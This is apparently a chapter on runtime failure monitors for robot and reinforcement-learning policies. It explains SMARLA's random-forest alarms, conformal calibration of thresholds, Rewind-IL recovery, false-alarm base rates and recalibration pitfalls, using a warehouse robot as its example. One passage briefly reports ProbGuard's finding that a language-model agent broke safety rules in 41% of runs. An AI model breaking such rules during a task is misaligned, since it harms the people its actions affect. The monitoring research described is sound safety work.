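Suppose again that the warehouse robot tips over whenever the slope in degrees times the load in kilograms exceeds 80. That product can serve as the score, with an alarm at 70 to allow for measurement error. A tilt sensor would measure the slope only once the robot was on the ramp. Storing the slopes on a map is better, because the alarm can then sound before the robot reaches the ramp.

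Few regions have such a simple formula. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) showed that a monitor can instead learn its score from failed and successful episodes. The method groups states by their Q-values, like STARLA, the team's earlier search tool.

1. Run the finished agent from random starts and label each episode safe or unsafe.
2. Turn each episode into a list with one entry per group, 1 if the agent visited the group and 0 if it didn't.
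3. Train a random forest to predict from this list whether the episode is unsafe.
4. During a new episode, update the list after every step and ask the forest for a new estimate.

If the m trees in the forest give an average estimate of p with a standard deviation of σ, the confidence interval is

p ± 1.96σ/√m.

SMARLA can use any of three rules, raising an alarm when the upper end of this interval, p itself, or the lower end reaches 0.5. Suppose 100 trees give an average of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The interval runs from 0.37 to 0.53, so only the upper-end rule raises an alarm.

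The interval measures how much the trees disagree. It is not a 95% interval for the true chance of failure, because all the trees learn from the same episodes, and adding more trees narrows it however wrong the forest is. The three rules are best treated as versions of the same threshold that differ in how cautious they are.

### How early and how accurate SMARLA was

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, with the same faults as in their STARLA experiments, and on a highway task in which a car must avoid other vehicles for 30 steps. They trained each forest on 2,200 to 4,000 episodes, of which 215 to 279 were unsafe. The best group widths gave 1,659 groups in Cart-Pole, 13,171 in Mountain Car and 136 on the highway.

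They then ran each agent for 1,000 new episodes. With the upper-end rule, SMARLA predicted all 99 failures in Cart-Pole, all 132 in Mountain Car and 40 of the 59 collisions on the highway. The table shows how many steps remained before the failure when the alarm came.

| Task | Rule | Average steps left | Fewest steps left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Upper end | 105 | 67 | 11 |
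| | Average | 96 | 46 | 2 |
| | Lower end | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | Upper end | 74 | 57 | 2 |
| | Average | 63 | 32 | 1 |
| | Lower end | 51 | 19 | 1 |
| Highway | Upper end | 3 | 1 | 46 |
| | Average | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| | Lower end | 3 | 1 | 38 |

In Cart-Pole, the upper-end rule gave at least 67 steps of warning but raised 11 false alarms, which seems a good tradeoff. On the highway, the choice of rule made little difference. The alarm came with about 45% of the episode left on average, but that was only three steps, and sometimes only one step was left. A team should compare the shortest warning with the time it needs to respond.

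The highway monitor also raised many false alarms. Even if all 59 collisions had set off an alarm, 44% of the alarms would have been false. The reported precision of about 96% doesn't reflect this because it averages over safe and unsafe episodes, and most episodes were safe. Early warnings don't make up for false alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that raises an alarm immediately in every run is useless despite its excellent detection time.

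SMARLA also ignores the order in which the agent visits the groups. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) instead learns a model of how the system moves from state to state, and reports more accurate monitoring than methods without one.

### Adding episodes from training

All of SMARLA's examples came from the finished agent. Collecting failures this way takes many more episodes when the agent is reliable. The three test agents failed in 6% to 13% of episodes, but at the warehouse robot's rate of 0.16%, collecting 215 failures would take about 134,000 random episodes. Starting episodes on ramps would produce that many failures in about 430 episodes, though a monitor trained only on those might not detect problems in corners.

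Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest adding unsafe episodes from late in training, when the policy was close to its final form, but leave this to future work. The extra failures could help, especially if they include rare kinds. But the logged Q-values come from older networks, so the same state may be assigned to a different group. Running the logged observations through the final network fixes this but doesn't correct outdated labels. Old failures that the final policy would recover from would cause false alarms. Worse, the halfway policy's successes on ramps would train the monitor not to raise alarms there.

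Old episodes are therefore safest used as extra training data for the score. The team should use new episodes of the final agent to set the threshold and measure the monitor's errors. They should also check the critic, since the groups depend on its Q-values.

### Conformal calibration

SMARLA's 50% threshold comes with no limit on its error rate. Conformal calibration provides one for false alarms, using only successful episodes.

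1. Collect n successful episodes of the final policy that played no part in training the score.
2. Record the highest score in each.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm target of α, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new episode's score exceeds it.

With 99 successful episodes and a 5% target, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the highest score of a new successful episode is equally likely to take any rank among all 100 scores, it has a 5% chance of ranking 96th to 100th and so exceeding the threshold. Because the method uses the highest score in each episode, the limit in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* covers a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

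A low target error rate requires many successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and a 5% target, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. With ten runs, even setting the threshold at the largest score only guarantees an error rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 1% target takes at least 99 runs. Some teams skip the n + 1 correction and use the plain 95th percentile, so their error rate is only approximate, as *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) acknowledges about its own threshold.

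The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 episodes the team might have collected. For any one set, the monitor's actual rate will usually be between 2% and 9%.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration episodes and the new one is equally likely. This assumption is reasonable for random episodes from one warehouse over a short period. The false-alarm limit applies to all starts together. Successful ramp runs make up only 0.05% of the robot's episodes, so a monitor could raise a false alarm in every one of them and still meet a 1% limit. To limit false alarms on ramps, the team has to calibrate separately on successful ramp runs.

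### Limiting missed failures

The calibration set contains no failures, so calibration does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. If the score were random and unrelated to the robot, the monitor would still hold false alarms to 5% but would miss about 95% of failures.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, limit missed failures by calibrating on dangerous situations instead. Suppose the team takes the highest score from each of 19 failed episodes and sets the alarm at the lowest of these. The alarm misses a new failure only if its highest score is below all 19, which has a 1 in 20 chance. The team still has to measure the false-alarm rate, which depends on how well the score separates failures from successes.

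*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the same idea for a robot that handles a bottle. It calibrates on runs that ended in a spill, which limits the chance of accepting an action that causes one. A backup controller takes over when the predicted risk is too high.

The warehouse team would need about 12,000 random episodes to collect nineteen failures, but only about 38 runs if it started them from ramps. If the team used the ramp runs, the 5% limit would apply only to similar ramp failures, not to failures in corners or new kinds of failure.

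Luo and colleagues also explain that missed alarms can cluster. Each dangerous situation has a small chance of going undetected, but one miss may make the next more likely. This matters little to a driver who will have at most one serious collision. But if a company runs hundreds of robots with one shared alarm threshold, a single new shelf could lead to the same missed failure throughout the building.

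### Rewind-IL

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines an alarm with automatic recovery. Its robot policies learned by imitating people rather than by reinforcement learning, but the monitor needs only the policy's plans and successful runs for calibration. At every step, the policy plans a short sequence of actions. The monitor's score is the mean squared difference between the new plan and the previous one, over the time steps both cover. A sudden change of plan suggests something unexpected has happened.

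After an alarm, the robot returns to the last safe intermediate state, such as the moment after a successful grasp, and tries again. A vision-language model chose these states beforehand from videos of the demonstrations.

On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the monitor caught 92% of failures and raised no alarm in 98% of successful episodes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 0.95. The best competing method, FAIL-Detect from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), reached 0.78. The new monitor did worst on towel folding, where it caught only half of the failures.

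| Alarm and recovery | Success, undisturbed | Success, with a person interfering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect's alarm, return to a safe state | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Rewind-IL's alarm, rewind until the signal clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

The last row shows that a good alarm helped little without a good place to return to. The figures come from 20 runs per task, and the robot always had a clear path back.

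Zheng and colleagues set the threshold with α = 0.001, but they pooled the scores of single frames from ten successful episodes, so the target false-alarm rate applies to each frame, not each episode. A 30-second episode at 30 frames per second has 900 frames. If their scores were independent, 59% of successful episodes would contain a false alarm. Scores in neighbouring frames are similar, however, and the measured rate was about 2%. This is a good test result, but ten episodes are too few to guarantee it. At α = 0.05, balanced accuracy fell to 0.51, hardly better than chance.

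### One alarm in eight

About a third of Zheng and colleagues' undisturbed episodes failed without the monitor, so most of its alarms would be real. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one in 15 alarms for the warehouse robot would be real, because the robot fails in only 0.16% of episodes.

A better monitor, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, would produce these results in 100,000 episodes:

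| | Robot would fail | Robot would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 144 | 998 | 1,142 |
| No alarm | 16 | 98,842 | 98,858 |

Only 144 of the 1,142 alarms are real, or about one in eight. Staff who check seven harmless alarms for every real one may start to ignore all alarms. Catching all 160 failures would raise the share of real alarms only from 13% to 14%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 59%.

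Knowing the failure regions helps even more. Corners and ramps make up 1.1% of starts and 94% of failures. If the monitor runs only there, with the same rates, it raises about 135 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 93% of alarms are real, but it misses about nine failures in the aisles that it would otherwise catch. The false-alarm rate will probably be higher in corners and on ramps, because a successful run on a ramp looks more like a failure than a run down an aisle does. If the rate were 10%, 59% of alarms would be real, still far better than one in eight.

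Another remedy is to require two different signs of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when recent observations look unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also uncertain. An unfamiliar scene is often harmless, because the policy may handle it well. The combined rule can't raise more false alarms than either sign alone, but it misses any failure that shows only one of them.

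### Choosing a response

Some responses to an alarm are more disruptive than others, so one threshold is rarely enough. Slowing down delays the agent by a few seconds and can be triggered by a weak signal, while stopping blocks an aisle and may require a technician. If one alarm in eight is real and stopping always prevents the failure, stopping is worthwhile only when a failure does more than about eight times as much harm as a stop.

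Intervening can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor for a language-model agent that acts in simulated environments. Without the monitor, the agent broke safety rules in 41% of runs and completed 59% of its tasks. With the monitor set to prioritize safety, the agent completed only 10%.

A second controller can sometimes complete the task. When a learned safety value falls below zero, *TAIL-Safe* (2026) switches to a recovery controller that steers the robot arm back to safety. The warehouse team already has the halfway policy, and using it for ramp starts would lower the overall failure rate from 0.16% to 0.11% without any training. The halfway policy is much worse in corners, so the switch must depend on where the robot is.

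If a failure does no damage, the robot can try again. In *FAR* (2026), Hao, Syed and colleagues allowed a simulated robot arm up to five attempts without resetting the scene. On six tasks, plain retries raised the success rate from 47% to 59%. Their method also adjusts the policy after each failure, away from the actions that preceded the largest falls in estimated value, and this raised the rate to 63%. The method has no failure detector, so it relies on feedback from the environment and a time limit to tell when an attempt has failed.

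The team should also test the handover by restoring states in which the monitor raised an alarm, starting the backup from there and counting how often it succeeds. A person who takes over by remote control needs time to understand the situation, and three steps of warning may not be enough.

### Drift and missing outcomes

A threshold can stop being valid even if the policy never changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, different operators and changed surroundings as reasons a conformal guarantee may not hold in use. The team can watch for such changes by tracking the alarm rate. If the robot normally sets off 11 alarms per 1,000 episodes, 25 would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 times. A normal alarm rate is weaker evidence that the threshold is still valid, since a faulty sensor can hide real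 failures, so the team should also check some episodes without alarms.

Interventions make the new data harder to interpret. When an operator stops the robot, nobody learns whether it would have failed. In the example above, the true failure rate without the monitor is 0.16%. The rate appears to be about 1.2% if the team records all 1,142 stopped episodes as failures, and 0.016% if it discards them.

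Recalibration can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the team recalibrates its monitor each month for a 5% false-alarm rate, using only successful episodes that raised no alarm. These episodes all scored below the old threshold, so the new threshold will be lower. The actual false-alarm rate rises to about 10% after one round and 14% after two.

To avoid both errors, the team can restore each stopped episode in a simulator and let the policy continue. Where a failure would be harmless, the team can also let the real episode continue after a random 5% of alarms and count each of those outcomes 20 times. The simulator is the only safe choice if the robot might hit somebody.

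### Repairing and retesting

Recorded takeovers are attractive training data because they show how to escape from a failure. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured what a policy learns from them. They collected 629 failures of one simulated robot policy, which acts on camera images and written instructions, and kept 384 for testing. For each training failure, they marked the interval in which it began. A person then took over from ten moments in that interval. This produced 2,400 successful recoveries in 14 hours of active control.

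They trained copies of the policy on different data with the same number of updates. To test recovery, they restored 240 of the held-out failures from the three easier difficulty levels and let each copy continue.

| Further training | Recovers from a held-out failure | Succeeds from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
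| Both in equal parts | 45.3% | 27.5% |

A team that retested only the old failures would have shipped the third policy, although its success from normal starts had fallen by two-thirds. Part of the loss came from speed, because the operator's commands were slower than those in the demonstrations and many runs reached the time limit. The experiment used one original policy, one operator and one training run per method, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other robots. Li and colleagues recommend measuring recovery and normal performance together. With a reliable monitor, a team could also keep the original policy for normal work and switch to the recovery policy only after an alarm.

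In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) repaired agents that play Super Mario Bros. They collected examples of successful play near the states where an agent had died. To avoid an abrupt change, they gradually increased the share of these examples in the agent's training data from zero to half.

In one level, the first repair fixed most of the failing tests but caused new deaths elsewhere, and safety got worse overall. A second repair fixed most of these, though one test still failed in three of five runs. In another level, the first repair brought test failures close to zero, yet the agents earned little reward because they kept dying at a point that no test covered. Ordinary training for another 15,000 episodes did not make the agents safer in either level.

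Retesting after a repair should cover the original failure, new cases from the same region, normal starts and every other known region. It should also include a fresh search for failures, as KataGo's repairs showed. The monitor needs new calibration episodes because retraining changes the Q-values, and a SMARLA forest trained on the old agent would rely on state groups that no longer mean the same thing.
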